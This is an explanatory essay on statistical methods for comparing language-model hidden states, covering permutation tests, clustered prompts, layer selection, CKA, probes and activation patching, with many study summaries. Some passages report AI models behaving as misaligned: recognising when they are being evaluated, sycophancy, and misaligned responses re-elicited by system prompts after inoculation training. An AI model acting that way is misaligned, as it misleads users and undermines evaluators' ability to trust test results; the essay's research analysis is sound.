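Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, extracted two kinds of direction and added them to the hidden states of four chat models. One kind made the models take more risks in simple games, and the other made them describe themselves as bigger risk-takers in questionnaires. The average similarity between directions of the same kind was 0.35 to 0.53 higher than between directions of different kinds, with d between 1.65 and 1.80. The 41-dimensional example has about the same d,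 although its raw gap is at least 70 times smaller.

Small standard deviations inflate d, as a study of ancient writing systems shows. In *Rerouting Connection*, Reddy (2025) used an image-recognition network to compare signs from the undeciphered Indus script with signs from other scripts. Scripts from the Tibetan-Yi Corridor in China had an average similarity of 0.635 to the Indus script, compared with 0.102 for Proto-Cuneiform and 0.078 for Proto-Elamite. Differences like these gave d values of up to 8.36, which Reddy attributes partly to standard deviations of only about 0.02 to 0.05. These raw gaps were large enough to be obvious without d, but when prompts share a template, a gap of only 0.002 can produce a d of 8.

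Reddy used the effect size d because the p-values were close to 0 in every test, as is common with many comparisons. But the comparisons were not independent, because the same signs appeared in many of them. Comparisons between prompts are also not independent when the same prompt appears in many of them.

### Why 4,950 pairs are not 4,950 observations

Two groups of 50 prompts give 1,225 pairs within each group and 2,500 between the groups, or 4,950 in total. Each prompt appears in 99 pairs, so one prompt with an unusual hidden state can lower 99 similarities at once. An ordinary t-test on the pairs treats those 99 similarities as independent evidence.

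The resulting error can be large. Suppose half the variance in the similarities comes from some prompts being less typical than others, and the other half is specific to each pair. For a group of 50 prompts, the true standard error of the average within-group similarity is five times the t-test's estimate. Adding more pairs from the same prompts would not help, because the uncertainty comes mainly from having only 50 prompts.

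There are even fewer independent observations if the prompts come from a handful of templates. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard formula for this loss of information, called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the average number of observations per cluster, and ρ is the correlation between observations in the same cluster. Dividing the total number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 100 prompts from five templates and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 6.7, so the prompts are equivalent to about 15 independent ones. The reduction is much smaller when every template contains both groups, because template-specific effects then largely cancel in the comparison.

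*The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of sycophancy in Gemini models, analysed 8,830 responses as if they were independent, although they came from only 350 prompts. The paper calculated that a within-prompt correlation of ρ = 0.171 gave a design effect of 5.15 and an effective sample size of about 1,716. The published confidence intervals should have been about 2.3 times as wide, but the main effects remained significant after correction.

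Counting the same prompt repeatedly is an easy mistake to miss because it leaves the estimate unchanged and only narrows the interval around it (*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, 2026). The usual corrections for clustering need many clusters, about 50 according to *GYROval*. With 11 to 20 clusters, a test that should give 5% false positives gives 8% to 12%.

### Results that were significant for tokens but not for prompts

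*From Prerequisites to Predictions* (Korun, 2026) measured how much the choice of unit of analysis matters. It tested whether three kinds of hallucination leave different traces in GPT-2's hidden states, with 15 prompts for each kind: vague openings such as "It is", ambiguous ones such as "The bank announced record levels of", and combinations of technical terms that the model had almost certainly never seen. GPT-2 continued each prompt for 60 tokens, giving about 900 tokens per group.

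For each token, Korun recorded the last-layer hidden state and its cosine similarity to the nearest of several cluster centres derived from ordinary text. The average similarities for the three groups were 0.9936, 0.9933 and 0.9930. Korun repeated the experiment 20 times with different random seeds and tested the differences both with every token as an observation and with a single average per prompt.

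The comparison between ambiguous and technical prompts was significant in 16 of the 20 runs when Korun treated each token as a separate sample, but in only one when Korun treated each prompt as one, which is the number expected by chance at the 5% level. Across the measures and comparisons, token-level tests were significant 4 to 16 times as often as prompt-level tests. Tokens in the same continuation share a topic and a context, so 60 of them provide much less information than 60 separate prompts would. The 4-to-16-fold range is specific to this experiment because it depends on how long the continuations are and how similar their tokens are.

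Korun concludes that the differences in similarity are "non-effects", which is too strong because a test with 15 prompts per group can easily miss a real difference. The hidden states were shortest for the technical prompts in 19 of the 20 runs, but the difference in length was significant in at most four. Korun regards this effect as real because its direction was so stable. However, all 20 runs used the same 45 prompts, so if these technical prompts happened to be unusual, nearly every run would show the same difference.

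Only new prompts could settle the question. Korun estimates that 30 per group would give an 80% chance of a significant result, but a standard power calculation for an effect of this size shows that about 60 per group are needed.

*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) treats a moderate d with a non-significant result in a cluster-based test as a sign that an apparent effect comes from counting dependent observations as independent. A real effect measured on too few prompts can also produce this combination.

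### A permutation test for the gap

A permutation test avoids the assumption that pairs are independent. It compares the observed gap with the gaps that arise when the group labels are random:

1. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of prompts once and keep the results.
2. Calculate the observed gap, which is the average of the A–A and B–B means minus the A–B mean.
3. Shuffle the labels "A" and "B" over the prompts, keeping the group sizes the same. If there are several templates, shuffle only within each template. If the prompts form matched pairs, swap the two labels in each pair with a probability of one half.
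4. Recalculate the gap with the shuffled labels.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, such as R = 9,999.
6. Count the number r of shuffled gaps that are at least as large as the observed one. The p-value is (r + 1) / (R + 1).

The shuffling has to move whole prompts because the similarity scores are correlated and therefore not interchangeable. For the same reason, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, shuffle answers and recompute the similarities when they test whether changing a prompt changes a model's answers. Their test compares the between-set similarities only with those among the original answers, so it can also detect a difference in variety. Averaging both within-group means, as in step 2, largely avoids this. In the earlier example with groups of unequal variety and no offset, the gap defined this way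 is only 0.0002.

How to shuffle depends on how the researcher built the prompts. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) compares each test item with and without language errors, and swaps the two versions at random in each of 10,000 permutations. Shuffling matched prompts freely would often put both members of a pair in the same group. Because paired prompts are unusually similar, this would raise the shuffled gaps and could hide a real difference.

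Shuffling can also control for length. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) shuffles category labels only among words of similar length, so a difference in length cannot produce a significant result. Researchers comparing prompts can likewise shuffle labels only among prompts with similar token counts.

The test can be adapted for estimated directions, but what to shuffle depends on the question. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) estimates a direction for emotional meaning in each of two languages. To test whether the directions are related, it shuffles the ratings among the words, which gives an expected similarity of 0. To test whether they differ, it shuffles the language labels. Each group is then a random half of the same pool, so the expected similarity is close to 1.

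A small p-value only shows that the hidden states differ between the groups by more than chance would explain. With enough prompts, almost any consistent change of wording, such as replacing "patient" with "doctor", will produce a significant difference, even if it has little effect on the model's answers.

### When there are too few templates to test

Shuffling within templates is impossible if each group has its own templates, because every template then contains only one label. The researcher has to move whole templates between the groups instead. The number of templates limits how small the p-value can be:

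| Templates per group | Different ways to divide them | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 35 | 0.029 |

With fewer than four templates per group, the result cannot be significant at the 5% level, even with thousands of prompts per template. The sycophancy study by Jain and colleagues uses one fixed description per persona, so it falls in the first row of the table.

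Kocielnik and colleagues had a similar limit, because their two directions that changed behaviour and five that changed self-description can be labelled in only 21 ways. The p-value was 0.049 in all four models because the true labelling gave the largest gap in each. They warn readers not to treat these p-values as evidence and point to the size and consistency of the gaps instead. The consistency is somewhat reassuring, but the four results are not independent, since the researchers built the directions in every model with the same methods and mostly the same texts.

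### Testing the largest gap over all layers

If a researcher tests each of 32 layers at the 5% level, an average of 1.6 will be significant even when the groups do not differ. A permutation test can correct for this. In each round, the researcher applies the same shuffled labels to every layer, calculates the gap at each layer, and keeps the largest. The p-value is the proportion of these maxima that are at least as large as the largest observed gap.

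Using the same shuffled labels at every layer preserves the similarity between neighbouring layers. The correction is therefore usually milder than dividing the threshold by 32, which ignores that similarity. Raw gaps vary in scale with depth, so they are best standardised before taking the maximum, by subtracting the mean of the shuffled gaps at each layer and dividing by their standard deviation. Otherwise, the layers with the most variable gaps will determine the maximum.

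Robbani used a maximum-over-layers test to find out where Mistral-7B uses information about demographic groups. Robbani inserted the output of a layer's attention heads from a prompt about one group into a prompt about another, then measured whether the model's predicted survey answers moved towards the first group's real answers. Each type of group had 12 pairs and 20 questions per pair, or 240 items. The table shows the p-values for the best layer, corrected for choosing it from 32 layers.

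| Type of group | Counting 240 items | Counting 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Race and ideology | 0.0005 | 0.066 |
| Race and religion | 0.0005 | 0.122 |
| Age and party | 0.015 | 0.266 |
| Religion and party | 0.036 | 0.210 |
| Education and income | 0.143 | 0.822 |
| Race and party | 0.177 | 0.524 |

Four of the six results are significant when the unit of analysis is the item, but none are significant when it is the pair. Robbani relies on the pair-level results because the 20 items in each pair involve the same two groups.

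Choosing a layer in advance makes a test much more sensitive. For race and ideology, the strongest effect was at layer 11, which Robbani had already singled out in an earlier analysis. Tested alone, that layer had a p-value of 0.002, compared with 0.066 after correcting for 32 layers. The lower value is legitimate only because the choice of layer did not depend on the results of testing all 32.

There are several other ways to deal with the choice of layer:

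- *Excess Separability* (2026) tests a single number that the researchers had defined beforehand, so it needs no correction for layers.
- *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) tests every layer and limits the expected proportion of false positives among the significant ones. This suits a search for several layers, whereas the maximum test limits the chance of even one false positive. The paper also counts a result only if it appears in the same direction in all four models.
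- *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) repeats its procedure for choosing a classifier's settings inside every permutation. The same approach works for any automatic choice, including the layer, the token position or the number of directions to remove.

### A correlation that disappeared within tasks

Combining prompts from different templates can create a gap even when the groups do not differ. Suppose two prompts have a similarity of 0.99 if they share a template and 0.95 if they don't, regardless of group. If 45 of the 50 prompts in group A use the first template and 45 of the 50 in group B use the second, most within-group pairs share a template and most between-group pairs do not. The gap is then about 0.025, five times the gap in the worked example, even though it is 0 within each template.

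Pooling can also produce a misleading correlation. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors. A function vector is a model's average hidden state on prompts with worked examples of a task, minus its average on prompts without them. Adding the vector to a hidden state can make the model perform the task without examples. Nadaf examined whether a vector from one prompt template also works on another, and whether the cosine similarity between the two templates' vectors predicts how well it works.

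In a preliminary study of Llama-3.1-8B with three tasks and eight templates per task, Nadaf found an overall correlation of −0.57 between similarity and accuracy on the new template. Within individual tasks, the correlations were only −0.15 for finding antonyms, −0.10 for capitalising words and +0.25 for reversing the sentiment of a sentence, so the overall figure alone does not show that more similar vectors transfer worse.

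The overall correlation between high similarity and failure came from differences between the tasks. The capitalisation and sentiment vectors were very similar across templates but almost never worked, even on the template they came from. The antonym vectors were less similar and worked 57% of the time on their own template. The p-value for the pooled correlation was below 10⁻²³³. A permutation test that shuffled accuracies only within each task would have guarded against mistaking differences between tasks for a relationship within them.

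The within-task correlations from this small study are weak evidence because two of the three tasks had almost no successful transfers, which left hardly any variation in accuracy for similarity to predict. Nadaf therefore repeated the study with 12 tasks and six models. The pooled correlation now ranged from −0.20 to +0.13 across models. A pair's task explained 40% to 58% of the variance in accuracy, and adding cosine similarity explained at most another 1.1 percentage points.

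In the Llama base model, the within-task correlations averaged about 0 but ranged from −0.51 to +0.28, so similarity may be informative for some tasks. Whether the vector worked on its own template predicted accuracy on other templates much better than similarity did, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93.

Similarity is also a poor guide to transfer between different tasks. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026), the similarity of two tasks' activations correlated at only 0.31 with transfer between them. *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games* (2026) found relatively high similarity among both tasks that helped each other and tasks that harmed each other.

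The same mistake can occur when researchers pool models. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) tests whether several internal measures predict how well 21 models transfer what they have learned between languages. One measure had a correlation of 0.84 with transfer. Its p-value was 0.0001 when the researchers shuffled the scores across all models, but 0.41 when they shuffled only within model families. The correlation may therefore only reflect differences between families. With so few models per family, the stricter test could have missed a real relationship, but another measure passed it with a p-value of 0.014.

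Some pooled results reflect a relationship within each group, but a pooled figure alone cannot show whether it does. Robbani's result is another example, since centring improved the overall correlation but made it worse within each type checked.

### What to report

A reader can judge the size and reliability of a gap if the paper states the following:

- The average A–A, B–B and A–B similarities, with enough decimal places to calculate the ratio of distances, before and after centring.
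- The standard deviation used for any Cohen's d, and whether it describes variation between pairs or between prompts.
- The number of prompts, templates and matched pairs in each group, as well as the number of pairs compared.
- How the researchers shuffled the labels, how many permutations they ran, and the smallest p-value the design allowed.
- Every layer, token position and preprocessing method they tried, and which of these they chose before seeing the results.
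- The gap for each template and task separately.
- The uncertainty of the gap, estimated by leaving out prompts. For example, the researchers can recalculate the gap on many random subsets containing 80% of the prompts. The standard deviation across these subsets is about half the standard error, so they need to double it.
- The difference in the model's answers between the groups, in units a reader can interpret, such as percentage points.

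## Checking the result with other measures and with interventions

A gap that passes a permutation test may still come from the wording of the prompts, an artifact of cosine similarity, or information in the hidden states that doesn't affect the model's output. Ruling out each explanation requires a different kind of check.

### Probes on unfamiliar templates

A probe can separate two groups perfectly without having learned the property of interest. In the sycophancy study, it could do so just by recognising four fixed persona texts. Leaving some prompts out of training does not prevent this if those prompts use the same templates as the rest.

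*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* gives another example, from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onward, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" almost perfectly separated true from false statements in new examples of the same form. On negated statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", its AUC in layers 4 to 10 was close to 0, so it ranked true statements below false ones almost every time. In those layers, the probe had probably learned whether the city and the country belong together, which makes a plain statement true and a negated one false. In the middle layers, it worked for both kinds of statement.

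Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, found a similar weakness in research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Researchers often train a probe to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat messages, but the two differ in format as well as purpose. Devbunova had a language model rewrite chat messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, and a probe trained in the usual way classified 94.5% of them as tests. The probe classified about 0% as tests when the rewriting made the language formal but left out the benchmark layout.

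Devbunova then trained a second probe on data in which format no longer predicted the label. The "evaluation" examples were benchmark questions and opening lines from a dialogue dataset, and the "deployment" examples were chat messages in both formats. This probe classed only 7.2% of the rewritten messages as tests, and Devbunova concludes that it had learned the underlying concept. However, all four kinds of prompt appeared in both the training and the test data. All the deployment examples came from one collection of chat messages, and little about an opening line of dialogue marks it as a test, so the probe may have learned to tell the collections apart instead. Testing it on prompts from new collections would have been more convincing.

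For prompts that share a template, a researcher can write several templates, include both groups in each, and leave whole templates out of training. With five templates, the researcher trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each has been used for testing. The test data should also use new wordings of the property itself, such as new persona descriptions.

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compared its probes with two other controls: simple classifiers based on prompt length or special tokens, and random directions with the same statistics as the trained probe. A random direction can have an AUC above 0.5. In the worked example with g = 0.5 and e = 1, a typical one would have an AUC of about 0.68, because it picks up equally small shares of the group offset and the evenly spread remainder.

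These controls can't detect every difference in wording. A classifier trained on the full text of the prompts is a more demanding baseline, but the sycophancy study did not report one.

### Distance relative to the within-group spread

The length of the group difference does not depend on the origin, so a long shared component cannot hide it. But it treats every direction alike, although a difference of 1 means more along a direction in which prompts hardly vary than along one in which they vary a lot. The Mahalanobis distance D corrects for this:

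D² = (μ_A − μ_B)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ_A − μ_B)

Here μ_A and μ_B are the group means, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the prompts within a group. The formula divides the difference along each independent direction of variation by the standard deviation in that direction, then squares and adds the results.

Suppose the means differ by 1 along each of two directions, and the standard deviation within groups is 5 along one and 0.1 along the other. The ordinary distance is 1.4, and both directions contribute equally. The Mahalanobis distance D is √(0.2² + 10²), or about 10, and almost all of it comes from the direction with little variation. If the remainders follow the same normal distribution in both groups, D also determines the lowest error rate a linear probe can achieve, which is 16% when D is 2 and 2.3% when D is 4.

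As with whitening, there are too few prompts to estimate Σ reliably. With 200 prompts in two groups, the within-group variation covers at most 198 directions. The group difference will almost always lie partly outside them, where the estimated variance is zero. The distance is then infinite, even if the researcher assigned the labels at random. Common remedies are to keep only a few dozen directions or to add a small constant to every variance.

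Even then, sampling error inflates the estimate of D, just as it inflates the length of the group difference. With 50 directions and 100 prompts per group, two groups with the same true mean have an expected D² of 1.35, or a distance of about 1.2. Recalculating D with shuffled group labels shows how much distance to expect by chance.

Template wording can affect both measures, and the Mahalanobis distance can exaggerate its effect. If each group has a single fixed wording, the formula divides the difference caused by wording by a within-group spread close to zero. Using 20 wordings per group adds their variation to the spread, which lowers the distance. A useful reference for the length of the difference is the length that results from swapping one irrelevant phrase for another. Tripathy and Buckmann's comparison of names associated with the same race served this purpose.

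A cruder measure, which researchers have used to choose a layer for probing, is the ratio of between-group to within-group variance. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that this ratio peaked at different layers for different tasks, so a layer chosen for one task may not suit another.

### What linear CKA compares

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a common alternative to cosine similarity, but it compares two networks or layers rather than two hidden states. It measures whether inputs that lie close together in one also lie close together in the other. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues introduced it in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019).

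Let X be a matrix with one row per prompt, containing the hidden states for n prompts. Let Y contain the hidden states for the same prompts in the same order, but from another layer, model or template. The calculation for linear CKA has three steps:

1. Centre the columns of each matrix by subtracting from every coordinate its average over the prompts.
2. Within each matrix, compute the dot product of every pair of rows. This gives two n × n tables.
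3. Treat each table as one long list of numbers and compute the cosine similarity between the lists.

A shorter formula gives the same result for the centred matrices, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

CKA does not change if we rotate or reflect all the hidden states in one matrix, or multiply them all by the same positive number. Because of the centring step, adding the same vector to every state has no effect either. CKA can change if we stretch some directions more than others, so it is not invariant to all invertible linear transformations. Kornblith and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because they proved that a measure invariant to all of them generally can't distinguish representations when there are at least as many dimensions as inputs.

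When prompts share a template, CKA can fail to detect the difference the researcher is looking for. If changing "patient" to "doctor" shifts every hidden state by the same vector, centring removes the shift and CKA is 1. A high CKA between matched doctor and patient prompts therefore shows that the scenarios are arranged similarly in both groups, but the hidden states themselves may still differ.

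Second, CKA can be close to 1 even when the two sets of hidden states are unrelated. For two unrelated sets of n random vectors with d dimensions, it is roughly d/(d + n), which is 0.95 for 200 prompts and 4,096 dimensions. Hidden states vary in fewer directions than random vectors, so the bias is usually smaller, but it is still worth computing CKA with the rows of one matrix shuffled to check. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) deals with this bias.

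### A length effect that changed sign

Mitra and Kumar replaced mean-pooled cosine similarity with CKA in their study of programming languages. Each row in their matrices represented a token that appeared in both programs. In CodeLlama-7B, length ratio predicted Python proximity with a standardised coefficient of +0.86 under cosine similarity and −0.37 under CKA. The variance explained by length and the two other predictors fell from 72% to 13%. They took this as further evidence that length had made Python look central.

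The reversal shows that the result depends on the method, but it is doubtful that the CKA version is correct. Mitra and Kumar also report a coefficient of +0.51 for a third measure, the RV coefficient, which according to Kornblith and colleagues is the same quantity as linear CKA. The same quantity can't give opposite signs on the same data, so the two calculations must have differed, perhaps in the centring or the choice of tokens.

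Only centring removes the shared vector, but the paper's formula for CKA has no centring step. The paper wrongly claims that CKA is invariant to invertible linear transformations and that this invariance removes the vector's effect. Adding a vector is not a linear transformation, so the invariance would not help. Without centring, a long shared component pushes CKA towards 1, as it does cosine similarity. A massive activation at a shared first token would do so even with centring. Either could explain the average CKA of 0.9997 reported for translated sentences.

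### Length of movement and cosine similarity

Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so a researcher may want to know whether length carries the information instead. In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, Furuya and Tanimura (2026) measured how far the hidden state moved from each generated token to the next while models solved problems. They averaged this distance over tokens and layers and used the average to predict whether the answer was correct. They then repeated the test with the cosine similarity between successive states.

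In reasoning models, the length of movement had much higher AUCs than cosine similarity. For three Qwen3 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, length scored 0.79 to 0.82 and cosine similarity scored 0.16 to 0.19. In two models without a reasoning mode, cosine similarity scored higher. Furuya and Tanimura concluded that in reasoning models, the signal lies mainly in the size of the movement rather than its direction.

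An AUC of 0.19 means that correct answers usually had lower cosine similarity than incorrect ones, so reversing the prediction gives an AUC of 0.81. Length measures distance while cosine measures similarity, so the table subtracts the published cosine AUCs from 1 to compare both fairly as distances.

| Model | GSM8K, length | GSM8K, cosine distance | MATH-500, length | MATH-500, cosine distance |
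|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (no reasoning mode) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (no reasoning mode) | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

Length and cosine distance are about equally informative on GSM8K, and length has a small advantage for most reasoning models on the harder MATH-500 problems. In the last two models, larger movements were associated with wrong answers by either measure, and cosine distance was as informative as length or slightly more so.

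For the Qwen3 models on GSM8K, the number of generated tokens predicted correctness with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.83, with shorter responses treated as more likely to be correct. Neither measure of movement clearly beat this count, which needs no access to the hidden states.

### Predicting which prompts bring back a suppressed behaviour

If hidden-state similarity reflects something the model uses, it should predict behaviour on new questions, and predict it better than comparing the prompts' text does. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, by Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, tests both predictions.

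Training a language model on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Inoculation prompting reduces this by adding an instruction like "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training and leaving it out afterwards. The bad behaviour then tends to appear mainly when the instruction is present, but other instructions can also trigger it, and Kwon and colleagues studied which ones do.

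In one study, researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on five harmful datasets and gave each model 18 system prompts. They sampled 50 responses to each of eight questions and had another language model judge them. In the 7-billion-parameter model, 1.2% of responses were misaligned with an empty system prompt and 48.1% with the original instruction.

The similarity score for each system prompt was an average over a separate set of questions. For each question, the score was the cosine similarity between the hidden state at the last token before the response and the average state over the training examples. The text baseline was the similarity between the system prompt and the training instruction according to BGE, a model that turns text into vectors.

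A second experiment repeated the plan with a harmless behaviour. The researchers trained the models to answer in another language and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always capitalize your responses" present during training. They then tested 20 system prompts on 400 questions. The table shows the rank correlations with behaviour.

| Behaviour | Model | Hidden-state similarity | Text similarity |
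|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned responses | 7 billion | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misaligned responses | 14 billion | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | 7 billion | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | 14 billion | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The correlations for capital letters are probably negative because "Do not write in uppercase" is on the same subject as the training instruction but means the opposite. A prompt to write like a town crier shares less text with that instruction but may well produce capitals. The text baseline was therefore easy to beat. A stronger baseline would have been another language model's prediction of how each prompt affects behaviour, or the original model's behaviour under the same prompts.

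The hidden-state correlations may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers used the layer with the highest correlation. They describe the prompts used to choose the layer as held out but list only one set for each behaviour. The text baseline involved no such selection. Selecting the best layer could account for part of the advantage for misaligned responses, but it could hardly account for the difference between 0.90 and −0.24. Both sets of prompts also include the training instruction, which is an easy case for either predictor. If it ranked first in both similarity and behaviour, leaving it out would lower a correlation of 0.89 only to about 0.87.

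Raw cosine similarity worked here without centring partly because every system prompt came with the same questions, and averaging over them cancelled much of what was specific to each question. The researchers also computed each correlation within one model and layer, so the shared component was about the same for all the prompts being compared. They used rank correlations, as in Robbani's study, so it did not matter that the similarities were crowded near 1. The outcome was behaviour on other questions, so differences in wording that did not affect the model's behaviour would have weakened the correlation.

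### The same text split into different tokens

*The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026) compared hidden states for prompts with identical text but different token splits. A tokeniser normally splits a string in one standard way, but other splits are possible, such as "Par" and "is" instead of "Paris". The study gave five models factual prompts that they answered correctly with the standard split, then tried 30 random splits of each prompt. It tested whether the cosine similarity between the hidden states for the standard and new splits predicted that the model would still answer correctly. It used the states at the last token of the subject, about a third of the way through the model.

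Across the five models and six datasets, cosine similarity had AUCs of 0.684 to 0.850. Edit distance, the number of token changes needed to turn one sequence into the other, had AUCs of only 0.526 to 0.674, so its best result was below the lowest for cosine similarity.

The characters were identical in every comparison, so similarity of wording or meaning cannot explain the result. As in the inoculation study, the researchers compared similarities with an observed outcome instead of interpreting their absolute size. However, each AUC covers all the prompts in a dataset. The model may have learned some facts so well that the hidden state stays similar and the answer stays correct under any split, which would raise the AUC even if similarity could not predict which splits of a given prompt fail. Calculating the AUC separately for each prompt would show whether it can.

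A third study shows why the text baseline matters. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) used the cosine similarity between two facts' hidden states to predict how much editing one fact in a model would disturb the other. This similarity had rank correlations of 0.70 to 0.92 with the size of the disturbance, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for a method based on gradients. But the study did not test text similarity as a predictor. Three of the five facts with the most close neighbours in GPT-J were Audrey Hepburn's places of birth, death and burial, whose prompts are almost the same, so matching words might have predicted much of the disturbance. The paper also reports inconsistent results for Llama 3. One table gives correlations of 0.80 to 0.88 with the shift in the model's outputs, and another gives 0.62 to 0.71 for what should be the same measurement.

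### Replacing a hidden state

Prediction still leaves open whether the model uses the difference, because similarity and behaviour could share a cause. Activation patching tests this directly. The researcher runs the model on a doctor prompt and saves one hidden state, then runs it on the matching patient prompt and puts the saved state in the same place. The effect is the share of the original difference in output that the replacement restores:

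effect = (patched output − patient output) / (doctor output − patient output)

If the probability of "yes" is 0.9 for the doctor prompt, 0.3 for the patient prompt and 0.75 after patching, the effect is (0.75 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3), or 75%. The two prompts need the same number of tokens so that their positions correspond. If they already give the same output, the denominator is zero and the effect is undefined.

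Patching at some positions always gives 100%. Replacing the state of the word "patient" before the first layer is the same as changing the word, and replacing the last token's state after the last layer completely determines the next-token probabilities. Patching at the layers in between is informative because it can show at which layer the information moves from the word to the last token.

Patching can also identify a layer without using the similarities. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues used a layer that earlier research had found through causal tracing, a form of patching. That layer's correlation with the disturbance was within one percentage point of the best layer's.

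### Adding or removing one direction

Patching transfers everything that differs between the two prompts, including wording. To test the group difference more specifically, the researcher can estimate its direction on one set of templates and add a vector in that direction to hidden states from another set. The vector should be about as long as the natural difference, unlike the 40-fold additions in the mortgage study.

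Removing a direction usually means setting the hidden state's component along it to zero, which brings back the problem of the origin. Suppose the shared component contributes 3 along the group direction, so that the groups lie at 3.5 and 2.5. Setting both to zero moves them by about 3, six times the group offset, and any change in output may come from the size of that move. It is better to move both groups to their midpoint:

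h′ = h − ((h − c) · u) u

Here c is the midpoint between the group means, and u is a unit vector along the group difference. This moves a typical state by only 0.5.

The usual control is a random direction, but it must change the hidden state by the same amount as the intervention being tested. In the worked example with 4,096 dimensions and an evenly spread remainder, removing a random direction with this formula would move a state by only about 0.02, so almost any result would look strong by comparison. Adding a random vector of length 0.5 is a fairer control. A stricter one is the difference between the hidden states of two prompts from the same group, rescaled to length 0.5, because the model's states vary in that direction. With 19 such controls, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05, and with 99 it is 0.01.

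### When removing the difference changes nothing

The model may still use the information even if removing it has no effect, because it can have more than one route to the answer. Suppose the last token already carries the "doctor" signal at layer 15, and attention at layer 20 can read it again from the word "doctor". If either route is enough for a "yes", the answer changes only when the signal is removed from the last token at layer 15 and the later attention step is also blocked.

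Adding the direction can help detect whether the model has other sources for the same information. In the sycophancy study, adding the approval shift reproduced most of the persona's effect, while removing the corresponding directions changed little. That is the expected pattern if the model responds to the direction but doesn't rely on it alone.

A more thorough test removes the direction at every token after the first difference between the prompts and at all later layers. The researcher should then train a new probe on the edited states, as Jiang did, to check that the information is gone. Making this many edits can damage the model in other ways, so the control needs the same number of edits of the same size.

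A null result also means little if the experiment could not have detected an effect. Replacing the entire hidden state at the same position with the one from the matching prompt shows how much that position can affect the output. If even this changes the probability of "yes" by only one percentage point, removing a single direction there is a poor test of whether the model uses the difference.
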